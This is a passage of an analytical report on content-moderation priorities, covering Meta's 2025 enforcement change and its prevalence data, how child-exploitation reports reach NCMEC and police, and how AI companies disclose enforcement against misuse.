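The jury had to decide whether Meta misled people, not whether it divided its staff sensibly. Meta's defence was also about disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026) quotes Meta's lawyer telling the jury that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets through. How honest a company is about its failures doesn't show whether it neglects grave harms.

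The verdicts may still change what Meta works on, but they total $942 million, less than six days of its 2025 profit. In October 2026, New Mexico won a separate penalty of $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy on Facebook, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). If a company set its priorities by the size of its fines, it would put privacy far ahead of protecting children.

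### What practitioners complain about

The lawsuits mostly concern one company, but the 33 practitioners in the workshops Blackwell held in June and July 2022 came from a wider range of organisations. They included current and former staff of Google, Meta, Twitter and Discord, as well as academics and people from non-profits. Nine had been moderators, some as volunteers.

Several people described a preference for what can be counted. One programme manager who pushed for better safety practices often heard colleagues say they basically only cared about numbers. A researcher said it is easier to report the total number of takedowns than the problems a company has prevented. A former Facebook product manager said performance reviews there rewarded new features, so people dropped the slow work of improving moderation. This is close to what the multitask model predicts, except that the rewarded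 task was launching products rather than removing spam.

A data scientist who had worked at Google and Facebook said that people see wrongful bans and other moderation mistakes immediately, while the damage from failing to moderate builds up slowly and is harder to quantify, so doing nothing is easier to justify. In the formula for bans, this means managers see W clearly and H poorly, and will tend to set the threshold too high even if they don't care about revenue.

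Another participant, however, said that software handles the easy cases, so the most difficult ones go to human reviewers. Staff may therefore spend much of their time on harms that are hard to classify.

The workshops can't show how common any of this is. Blackwell recruited participants partly through her own contacts, and most were Western, white and highly educated. Few came from the outsourced workforce that does most of the reviewing. The sessions began by asking everyone to list obstacles to good moderation, which naturally produced complaints. They took place before the mass layoffs at Twitter in late 2022 and before language models changed much of the work.

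### When grave harms come first

Companies do assign staff to severe harms that add little to their totals, as Meta did when it removed a terrorist organisation's accounts and OpenAI does in its deeper investigations, but the timing often seems to depend on outside pressure. Meta set up a child safety task force after the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that Instagram was helping to connect a large network of paedophiles. At the trial, Meta's lawyer argued that a responsible company should act on criticism from any source. Levine replied that he and the reporter had found the problem within minutes, and asked why Meta couldn't have started years earlier.

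Fraud rose up Meta's list in a similar way. By 2025, with regulators in several countries demanding action, the company gave scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of its legal, financial and reputational risks. Stone said it had greatly expanded the staff working on scam ads and that user reports of these ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users had given up on reporting them. In 2023, Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters messaging users.

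## What happened when Meta aimed its automated enforcement at severe violations?

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that it would mostly wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones. This is the closest any large platform has come to publicly testing what happens when a company shifts enforcement from minor violations to severe ones. Meta has published figures from before and after the change, but they provide much more information about minor harms than severe ones.

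### What changed in January 2025

Ortutay (2025), in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*, quotes Meta's examples of severe violations: terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta would now rely more on user reports for subjects including bullying, harassment and self-harm. According to *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had been "censoring too much trivial content".

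Meta audited its detection software and switched off the parts that made too many mistakes. It also raised the confidence threshold for the remaining software to remove a post, and sometimes added more layers of review. Under the earlier formula for bans, a higher threshold makes sense if a company decides it has been underestimating W, the harm done by a mistake. Meta still hid bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers without waiting for reports, though.

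None of these steps necessarily moves effort to severe harms. When a company switches off a classifier for insults, it frees the reviewers who checked what the classifier flagged and the engineers who maintained it. Meta's integrity reports don't give the number of staff who then moved to teams handling terrorism or child exploitation. Meta could have cut its work on minor harms without adding any on severe ones.

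At about the same time, Meta also ended its American fact-checking programme, began showing people more political content and loosened its rules on hate speech, for example by allowing users to call gay people mentally ill.

### Eighteen months of figures

The table shows how the prevalence of two kinds of content on Facebook changed. "Little change" means that Meta described prevalence as generally stable and did not list bullying among the exceptions.

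| Quarter | Bullying and harassment | Violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change in violent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.07–0.08% | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Little change | Higher | Changes meant to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Higher | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes in how reviewers labelled samples |
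| Q4 2025 | Little change | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | Little change | 0.20–0.21% | World events |

Violent content was about three times as prevalent in mid-2026 as before the change. Much of that increase may only reflect a change in Meta's labelling, because prevalence was especially high in the quarter when the labelling changed. The second quarter of 2025 is better evidence that the new approach made violent content more prevalent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes, and says Meta has since taken steps to limit the damage.

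The first rise in bullying was small, about one extra view in 10,000, and Meta attributed it to a spike in March. The rise returned bullying to roughly its level in the third quarter of 2022, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement* (2022) put at 0.08%. But the measure leaves out a lot of bullying, because Meta counts only cases that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context.

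A small worldwide average could also hide a large local change. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, wrote in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that the new hate speech rules applied worldwide immediately, while other major changes at first affected only American users. If Americans accounted for a tenth of views and the whole rise in bullying happened among them, the worldwide rise of 0.01 percentage points would mean a rise of 0.1 points in the United States, more than doubling prevalence there.

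Removals fell much more than prevalence rose. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Facebook acted on 3.4 million items of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest total since 2018. Spam removals halved in one quarter, from 730 million to 366 million. The looser rules explain some of the fall in hateful content removals but not the fall in spam removals, which may have happened because spammers posted less or because Meta let more through.

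Proactive rates also fell in several areas, inevitably, because Meta was waiting for more reports. The drop confirms that Meta carried out its plan, but it is weak evidence of whether users were worse off.

### Fewer mistakes, or just fewer removals?

Meta's main argument for the change was that its software removed too many harmless posts. In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that 10% to 20% of those removals were mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the summer, it said the reduction was more than 75%.

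A company can halve its mistakes by removing half as many posts. If 15% of the posts it removes are harmless, it makes 150 mistakes when it removes 1,000 posts and 75 when it removes 500. Meta did not explain how it calculated the American figures, so we can't tell from them whether its decisions became more accurate.

The error rate is more informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide mistakes at under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram. By mid-2026, the rates were about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram. The estimate in late 2024 was 10% to 20%, so accuracy seems to have improved, provided Meta calculated the earlier and later estimates in the same way.

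Even the lower rates leave many people with a grievance. Meta wrongly removed 36.5 million items from Facebook and 16.2 million from Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many errors, and pointed to reports that the company had been heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content. Many people who break the rules don't mean to. When Meta offered first-time offenders a short course instead of a penalty, nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule.

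The trade could therefore have been worthwhile even if severe abuse stayed the same. On a service with 100 billion views a day, a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the prevalence of bullying is 10 million more views of it a day. If the change also saved 300,000 harmless posts a day from removal, it did more good than harm as long as a wrongful removal was at least 33 times as bad as one view of bullying. A wrongful removal may well be that much worse, since many of those views are by strangers who scroll past. But some are by the victim, and the average harm per view is a poor guide to the harm of those.

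### Did Meta catch more of the severe abuse?

The best series of figures is on child exploitation. Meta publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC, and separates reports of illegal images from those about inappropriate interactions with children. The second group includes grooming, trafficking, adults soliciting images from a child, and cases where a child is in imminent danger.

| Quarter of 2025 | All reports to NCMEC | Inappropriate interactions | Share of all reports |
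|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 million | 281,000 | 17% |
| Second | 2.0 million | 528,000 | 26% |
| Third | 2.0 million | 486,000 | 24% |
| Fourth | 2.6 million | 660,000 | 25% |

Reports about interactions more than doubled during the year, while reports about images rose by roughly 40%. This is consistent with Meta having put more work into abuse that is hard to detect, and it is the most encouraging evidence from the change.

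The increase in reports is still weak evidence of better detection. Reports about interactions rose by 88% between the first quarter and the second and then fell slightly, which looks more like the effect of a new detection tool or reporting practice than steady improvement. The totals don't show how many reports were accurate or useful to the police, who had complained about the quality of Meta's tips.

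The comparison also depends on the starting quarter. In the second quarter of 2024, Meta sent over 2.7 million reports about shared images, more than in any quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) also explains that the company had begun to combine copies of the same viral image, so an image shared 100 times in a day led to one report instead of 100. Such a change can greatly reduce the total while police receive the same information.

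Later figures for child exploitation are hard to interpret. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million items of such content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them itself. That share is so high that it could barely rise even if Meta's detection improved.

The evidence on terrorism, if anything, suggests that Meta made less effort. Social Media Today noted that Meta took less action against dangerous organisations in the second quarter of 2025, although this was one of the areas it had promised to concentrate on. The drop could also mean that terrorists posted less.

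The clearest case of Meta adding staff to tackle a severe harm is in an area where it publishes no regular count. In August 2025, Meta said that over the previous year it had invested in a dedicated team to find accounts linked to drug cartels and other criminal organisations, including people who smuggle migrants and weapons across the Mexican border. This is evidence of effort, though the team may have started before January. Its results won't appear in Meta's enforcement figures for dangerous organisations, which exclude human trafficking and organised crime.

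Fraud has the opposite problem, since Meta has only just begun to publish counts and has no earlier ones to compare them with. It found 92% of the scam ads it removed in 2025 before anyone reported them. The drop in user complaints about scam ads is no better a test of the enforcement change, because the 18-month period Meta cited began well before it.

The company still announces large totals for severe abuse. In December, Meta (2026) said that in three months it had removed over 1.8 million accounts it suspected of sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish someone's intimate pictures. If the same few thousand criminals opened most of those accounts, the number of victims could have stayed the same. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia have shown signs of moving to other countries under pressure, and Meta (2026) concedes that disrupting threats "rarely eliminates them".

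A survey would have been a much better test. If Meta had repeated Instagram's 2021 question about unwanted sexual advances with similar groups of teenagers in late 2024 and late 2025, it would have learned whether fewer teenagers were receiving such advances.

### What the critics predicted

Béjar, the former Meta engineer who had warned the Senate about Instagram, was more worried about the reliance on user reports than about the end of fact-checking. He said Meta knew that a post has done most of its harm by the time someone reports it and a moderator reviews it.

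The loss from waiting for user reports can be large. An abusive post might get 1,000 views, 800 of them on the first day. Software that blocks it immediately prevents all 1,000, while a moderator who removes it a day later, after a report, prevents 200. If users report only one such post in five, relying on reports prevents an average of 40 views per post instead of 1,000. One in five is a high estimate if, as Béjar has testified, hardly anyone who has a bad experience finishes reporting it.

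His argument is strongest for abuse that software recognises easily. The old software probably caught few veiled insults that only the victim understands, so waiting for a report of one does little extra harm. But some abuse is never reported. A teenage victim may be too ashamed or afraid, and members of a hateful group are unlikely to report one another.

Béjar was especially worried about young people. Meta's exemption for teenagers should have reduced that risk, at least for those who gave their real age. He also predicted that outsiders wouldn't be able to see the effects because Meta wouldn't be open about what teenagers experience. He has been largely right, since the company's integrity reports have no separate prevalence figures for teenagers.

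CCDH warned more specifically that Meta could stop enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. That did not happen. According to *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules*, Meta kept removing millions of hateful posts, but its proactive enforcement fell by roughly half.

CCDH also estimated that the change could lead to 277 million more harmful posts a year, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. Stable prevalence doesn't refute this. That is about 760,000 posts a day. If each got 10 views, they would make up under 0.01% of views on a service with 100 billion views a day, which would barely show in Meta's figures. If each got 100 views, they would add nearly 0.08 percentage points, which would have been noticeable. Without knowing how many people see a typical harmful post, we can't tell how far off the forecast was.

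For its own test, published in June 2026, CCDH collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, 50 from each party, in the six months before and after the change. It used language models to identify the abusive ones. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600.

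The classifier's errors probably don't explain the increase. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* puts the classifier's accuracy at about 79%. If that means a fifth of the flagged comments were harmless in both periods, abuse still tripled.

Political changes at the time are a more serious problem for the study. Meta changed its enforcement two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and it was also showing people more political content. Politicians who get three times as many comments will get about three times as much abuse, even if moderation stays the same. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had the same problem. The Jerusalem Post reported its finding that antisemitic comments to Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 a day to nearly 30 after 4 February 2025, the day Trump proposed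 that the United States take over Gaza.

Meta disputed CCDH's conclusions and said its own reports showed no rise in hateful conduct during 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against U.S. Lawmakers*. Both could be right, because even if each of the 54,000 extra abusive comments had 1,000 views, together they would make up about 0.0003% of six months' views on a service of the size assumed above. Meta's looser definition of hate speech may also matter. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, argues that after such a change the figures probably don't reflect what is happening on the platforms. If two-fifths of the posts that used to count as hateful become acceptable, measured prevalence falls by two-fifths even though users see the same posts.

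The threats also show that a company that prioritises whole categories of harm will sometimes put the more serious case second. Meta's announcement did not name threats of violence among its examples of severe violations, and CCDH says Meta's software began looking for them less actively. Yet a threat to kill a member of Congress can be far more serious than an ad for a small amount of cannabis.

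Meta probably has the data to settle much of this argument. If some changes reached American adults first, it could compare the prevalence of bullying among them with the prevalence among teenagers or users in other countries over the same months. A rise only among American adults would be hard to attribute to the news or to new labelling methods. Outsiders can't make this comparison because Meta has published prevalence figures only for each platform as a whole.

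### Newer AI and fewer contractors

In March 2026, Meta announced a second change, which may matter more for severe harms than the first. It is introducing more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and relying less on outside contractors, according to daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. It plans to switch to them in each area only once they consistently outperform its existing methods.

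Meta reports three early results. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A third system cut user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people by 80%.

The solicitation result is the most promising, because it suggests that a company can sometimes catch more abuse while making fewer mistakes. Meta's staff had once called this area severely under-resourced, and cheap, accurate software would help with that. The impersonation result is weaker evidence of new priorities, since in 2022 Meta was already concentrating on fraudsters who posed as celebrities. Meta gave no results for grooming or terrorism. In its latest enforcement report, Meta credits language models with reducing prevalence only for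 adult nudity, which software already detected well.

If the new systems work, they could free reviewers for investigations. Meta says it wants people to concentrate on the hardest and most sensitive decisions, and that people will still decide when the company is legally required to inform the police. But Meta could also use the savings to employ fewer people. Cutting contractors while promising more expert attention to difficult cases is consistent with either outcome.

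The systems have also brought complaints about wrongful bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that people were losing their Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and often could appeal only to another AI system. Meta had said in March that humans would make the final decision on such appeals. Its published precision figures don't measure how common the problem is, because they cover removed posts, not closed accounts.

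## In child protection, do known images crowd out abuse in progress?

Nearly every case of child sexual exploitation is serious, so a team can't justify favouring some cases by calling the others trivial. The cases differ mostly in how easy they are to detect, with known images the easiest and grooming the hardest. If teams favour harms that are easy to count, work on known images should be taking time away from children who are in danger now.

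### Why a picture is easier to find than a conversation

Hash matching only works on images that somebody has already examined. Analysts at NCMEC check an image or video at least three times before they add its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million fingerprints, and 78 companies had access to it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

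Some fingerprints match only exact copies, so resizing a picture defeats them. Others, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also recognise a picture that someone has compressed or edited, but they occasionally match two different pictures. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that switched PhotoDNA on and within 90 minutes had so many matches, many of them false, that its few moderators would have needed eight months to check them. Hash matching takes little effort per image once a system is mature, but it can give a company that is just starting more matches than it can check.

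Classifiers can find new images, which are important out of proportion to their number because the child may still be living with the abuser. Once a person has confirmed a new image, the company can add its fingerprint to a list of known images. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that vetted organisations can use for free and that also signals whether a picture may be AI-generated. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 200 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200. Reviewers would look at about 480 fewer innocent pictures, and about 38% of the flags would be right instead of 20%.

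Results at other companies varied. Reviewers at fal, which runs AI image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images. At invideo AI, a video software company, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, and the companies' users probably upload different material, so neither predicts how well the classifier would perform elsewhere.

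Grooming often involves no illegal image until late on, if at all. Software that reads text can help, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, points them to a commercial tool that looks for signs of exploitation in messages as well as pictures. But the signs are ambiguous, and conversations are harder to report than pictures. When Grossman and colleagues did their research, NCMEC's form had no structured place for chats, so companies pasted them into a free-text box or attached them as files, which police often could not open without a warrant. State laws in the US also differ on what grooming is and whether it is a crime.

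Coercion is hard to detect because a boy being blackmailed for more pictures may take and send them himself, and he has strong reasons to keep quiet. During live abuse over video, there is no stored file to compare with known images, so a platform would have to judge the stream as it runs, which it can't do if the call is encrypted.

### Anthropic's 193 cases

Few companies say how they found the cases they report. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives this information for the company's reports to NCMEC from January to June 2026.

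| Type of report | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Known images found by hash matching | 12,614 | 84% |
| New images found by a classifier | 2,018 | 13% |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% |
| Not in any listed category | 254 | 2% |
| All reports | 15,079 | 100% |

The three published categories add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254. That is more than the number in the grooming category. If all 254 were grooming, that category's share would rise to 3%.

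These shares would match the true mix of abuse only if Anthropic were equally good at finding each kind. Suppose it catches 95% of the known images that users upload but only 5% of the grooming and trafficking cases. The real numbers would then be about 13,300 and 3,900, a ratio of 3.4 to 1, compared with 65 to 1 in the reports. A chatbot company also sees an unusual part of grooming, because the offender is usually talking to the child on another service and might use Claude only for help writing the messages.

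The shares also don't measure effort. If a reviewer spent one minute on each hash match, all 12,614 would take 210 hours. The 193 other cases would take as long if they averaged 65 minutes each, which is not much time to read a long conversation and work out who is in danger.

It is too early to look for drift in these figures. Anthropic reported a total of 5,005 "pieces of content" for the second half of 2025 but didn't break it down by method. One report can contain several pieces of content, so even the two totals aren't comparable.

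### Twenty-one million reports

NCMEC receives reports from companies and the public through a system called the CyberTipline. Its 2025 figures include the following.

| Type of report | Number in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 21.3 million | Up 4% |
| Online enticement, which includes grooming and sextortion | 1.4 million | Up 158% |
| Child sex trafficking | Not stated | Up 323% |
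| Urgent, or a child in imminent danger | Over 53,000 | Not stated |
| Financial sextortion | About 50,000 (137 a day) | Up 37% |
| Directly from a victim | Over 5,700 | More than doubled |
| Violent groups that push children to harm themselves or others | Over 3,000 | Up more than 125% |

About 1 in 400 reports was urgent. Some of the small categories are among the most serious. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who have killed themselves after financial sextortion, in which the offender demands money.

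Reports of enticement and trafficking grew in large part because of the REPORT Act, a 2024 American law that required companies to report these offences, as they already had to report abuse images. Enticement reports rose by about 860,000 in 2025, slightly more than the rise in total reports. There had been few enticement reports before partly because the law did not require companies to make them. The increase doesn't show how much of the abuse was new, or whether companies began to look harder or passed on cases they already knew about.

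Reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Fight the New Drug, which campaigns against pornography, says NCMEC attributed the fall partly to companies, including Meta, starting to bundle reports about the same viral image. Amazon's AI division added to the count in 2025 by sending over 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in data for training AI. None contained information that police could use to find an offender or a victim.

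Companies attached 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos to their reports in 2025. Only 13.9 million of the images and 7.3 million of the videos were distinct, so most of the files were repeats. NCMEC's software recognises files that its analysts have already labelled, which lets them concentrate on newer material. Here hash matching frees time for abuse that may still be going on, rather than crowding it out. The repeats also do harm. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over the past 20 years.

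### Two reports that look the same

Known images are more likely to crowd out other work at police departments than at companies or NCMEC, because software can't do a detective's investigating. Grossman and colleagues, most of them then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, interviewed 66 people for their study, including platform staff, police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. They also spent three days interviewing staff at NCMEC's headquarters, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*.

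Their main finding concerns triage, the decision about which reports to investigate first. An officer may have two reports, each about someone who uploaded one illegal picture, and no way to tell from them that one leads nowhere and the other would lead to a man who is abusing a child. A detective on one of the 61 regional task forces may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, which leaves about 54 minutes for each in a working year of 1,800 hours. A full investigation, with search warrants and examination of the suspect's devices, can take six months.

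Poor reports waste some of those minutes. Many companies leave out details such as the internet address from which the user uploaded the file. Others report memes, which may be technically illegal but are shared as a joke or in outrage, without ticking the box that marks them as memes. Closing such a report takes an officer several minutes, and some officers get a warrant first. Because of a 2021 court ruling, many police forces won't open a reported file without a warrant unless someone at the company has looked at it. A company that reports hash matches automatically therefore saves its reviewers time and spares them a disturbing picture, but it may take up far more police time than it saves.

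NCMEC has been reluctant to put its advice to companies in writing because an appeals court held in 2016 that it counts as part of the government. If it told companies what to search for, judges might treat the searches as illegal government searches and throw out the evidence.

Interviews can't establish how common each problem is, and the officers disagreed. One in a local department called 90% of the reports he received "garbage", although his task force had already filtered them. Another, in a well-resourced department, said very few were truly unusable. Some reports may seem poor because a department has too few detectives to investigate them.

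Pfefferkorn's *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024) described key improvements within months of the study. The REPORT Act required companies to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, so the evidence is less likely to be gone when an officer asks for it. AOC Safe Environment's *The CyberTipline* explains that the Act also addressed the legal worries of cloud providers that might work for NCMEC.

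The reports seem to have become more useful. NCMEC judged only 49% of them actionable in 2022. In 2025 it classed 18.8 million as actionable and 4.5 million as informational, a split of about 81% to 19%. These add up to more than the year's total, perhaps because some reports go to more than one country. But bundling viral images would raise the actionable share even if no company filled in its forms better. NCMEC still names 12 companies, including Zoom and the chatbot maker Character Technologies, that left out the location of the offence in more than half of their reports. It says three others on the list, Amazon's AI division, Grindr and xAI, improved in early 2026.

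American police may have more reports to read than before, even though the worldwide total has fallen. The task forces received about 909,000 reports in 2023, and in 2025 NCMEC traced 1.9 million to individual states, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

### When more reports tell police less

Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the law for his company's large number of reports, and an economic model by Takáts (2006), *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, supports the idea. It covers banks, which must report suspicious payments to the government. Banks face fines if they fail to report a payment that turns out to be money laundering, but not if they report an innocent customer. Companies face the same imbalance with pictures of people who might be under 18.

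To take an invented case, suppose a platform reviews 1,000 sexual pictures of young-looking people, and 100 show someone under 18. Its reviewers judge nine pictures in ten correctly. They will find 180 suspicious, of which 90 are illegal, and clear 820, of which 10 are illegal. A picture they have cleared thus has a probability p of about 1.2% of being illegal. If d is the chance that the authorities discover and punish a missed case, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing a report, the platform will report the cleared pictures too when

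p × d × F > c

If a report costs $5 to file and the platform has a 10% chance of being punished for an illegal picture it doesn't report, any fine above about $4,100 is enough to make it report the unsuspicious pictures too. The police then receive 1,000 reports instead of 180, and can no longer use them to tell which pictures are suspicious. If they have time to investigate 100, chosen at random, they will find about 10 illegal pictures, instead of the 50 they would have found if the platform had reported only the suspicious ones.

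The maximum fine for failing to report was $300,000 when Grossman and colleagues wrote, and the REPORT Act has since raised it to $1 million. American law punishes only deliberate failures, so d should be tiny for an honest mistake. But with a $300,000 fine, a d of 0.14% is enough to make the platform in the example report everything. One platform employee told the researchers that nobody ever confirms that a company has done enough, and another asked them whether it was right to over-report.

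A bank that faces no fine won't check payments at all, so Takáts concludes that the best fine is high enough to make it check but low enough that it doesn't report everything. In the example, such a fine exists only if checking a picture costs no more than 7.2 times as much as reporting it. If automation cuts the cost of a report from $5 to 10 cents while checking still costs $1, no fine will both ensure checking and prevent blanket reporting. Takáts therefore suggests charging a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole.

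Online platforms differ from the banks in the model in two ways. The government can fine a bank that never checks its customers if one of them launders money, but it can't fine a platform for not searching, so heavy fines could also discourage platforms from searching. The model also assumes that a bank can't tell the government how suspicious a payment is. Companies can roughly indicate how suspicious a picture is on NCMEC's form, which has boxes for severity and memes and space for comments, so they could report every doubtful picture without misleading the police. Some companies deliberately leave out comments because they fear a wrong guess would damage a prosecution. For example, when an account has probably been hacked, one company gives the dates of password changes and lets officers draw the conclusion.

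The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts found that American banks filed more reports every year from 1996 to 2004, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, particularly after the attacks of September 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports, and not just low-quality ones. Pressure can evidently improve reporting when banks have been doing too little, and the same may be true of platforms that had never reported grooming.

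### From an old picture to a current abuser

The best argument for spending time on known images is that reports of them can lead police to offenders and victims. One report about a single uploaded picture led to five arrests, including the arrest of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. An officer told Grossman and colleagues that many of his big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. Another officer estimated that 3.8% of the reports in his state in 2022 led police to rescue a child or to contact one who was being sextorted. At that rate, a detective who receives 2,000 reports a year would have 76 such cases.

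That estimate is one officer's figure for one state, and it covers reports of all kinds, so the rate for known images alone could be much lower. Still, it is a reason not to treat a hash match as clerical work that police could safely drop. Police need a way to tell which uploaders are also abusing children. Hirschtritt, Tucker and Binder call these people "mixed" offenders in *Risk Assessment of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Offenders*.

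British police use the Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool (KIRAT) to assess how likely a suspect who views indecent images is to become a contact offender, meaning someone who abuses a child in person, according to the police inspectorate HMICFRS's *Kent internet risk assessment tool (KIRAT)*. A validation study, *KIRAT*, tested the second version on 374 police files from 11 British forces, all on people convicted of image offences between 2001 and 2013. Of these people, 170 had also been convicted or accused of contact offences against children.

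About 45% of the KIRAT study's sample were known or alleged contact offenders, and the share in an ordinary queue of suspects may be much lower. If so, a tool's high-risk ratings would be wrong more often in the queue than in the study. Suppose a tool rates 80% of contact offenders and 30% of other suspects as high risk. In a sample like the study's, 69% of the people it rated high risk would be contact offenders. In a queue of 1,000 suspects that included 100 contact offenders, only 23% would be.

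Even that would be very useful. The tool would put 350 of the 1,000 suspects in the high-risk group, and by investigating them first, the police would reach 80 of the 100 contact offenders with about a third of the work. But the other 20 would be among the 650 low-risk suspects investigated later, so the children those offenders were abusing would wait longer for help.

Accuracy figures for a related checklist, CPORT, suggest that this kind of ranking is feasible. *Validation Study of the CPORT Using a Scottish Sample* tested how well the checklist predicted which convicted image offenders would offend again. For any sexual reoffending it scored 0.78, meaning that if you picked one man who reoffended and one who didn't, CPORT would rate the reoffender as riskier 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For new image offences the score was 0.74. Predicting whether a convicted man will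 reoffend is a different task from working out what an unknown suspect is doing now, so KIRAT could be more or less accurate.

KIRAT also ranks only people whom police already suspect of having images. A sergeant can't use it to decide whether the next free detective should take its top-ranked suspect or a mother's complaint about messages to her daughter. A force that used KIRAT to set its whole workload would favour the kind of case that hash matching supplies.

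### Quicker investigations and earlier warnings

OpenAI's other announcements in November 2026 address abuse in progress more directly than its classifier does. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes support for police who investigate crimes against children. The first tool will help officers read long chat logs, spot possible connections and build timelines, with each finding linked to the original text. If it works, it will save time on the evidence that takes longest to review. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange signals about child exploitation. That could help them catch groomers who switch apps.

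The free classifier could add to the detectives' backlog, because small companies that never looked for new images can now find them. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that OpenAI requires users of the classifier to be able to review what it flags and report it to NCMEC. ROOST, which makes free safety software, offers a program that does both. Human review should keep out some false alarms, and it lets police open a file without a warrant if the company records that someone viewed it. OpenAI's model card for the classifier (2026) lists internal signals for severe subcategories of abuse, which could help reviewers put the worst images first.

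When people try to find abuse material, ChatGPT now warns them of the consequences, points them to help and pauses their access for 24 hours, Newsroom America reports. Repeated attempts can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. Two researchers who had independently evaluated a trial of such messages advised OpenAI on the warnings. A warning that persuades someone to stop would prevent harm without producing a report, so more effective warnings would leave OpenAI with fewer cases to count.

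## Where do AI companies look for misuse, and what do they miss?

AI companies tell the public less about their enforcement than platforms do. Meta reports its removals by type of violation, but Anthropic gives only a total for its bans, which was 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also describes a few severe cases in detail, but outsiders can learn almost nothing else about its enforcement.

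### Eleven million bans

Anthropic bans about 63,000 accounts a day. Many of these bans may have little to do with abuse, because the company can also close an account for breaking its terms of service or for being used in a country where it doesn't offer Claude. The total includes every ban equally, whether the user was a student getting round the country rule or a spy using Claude to steal state secrets.

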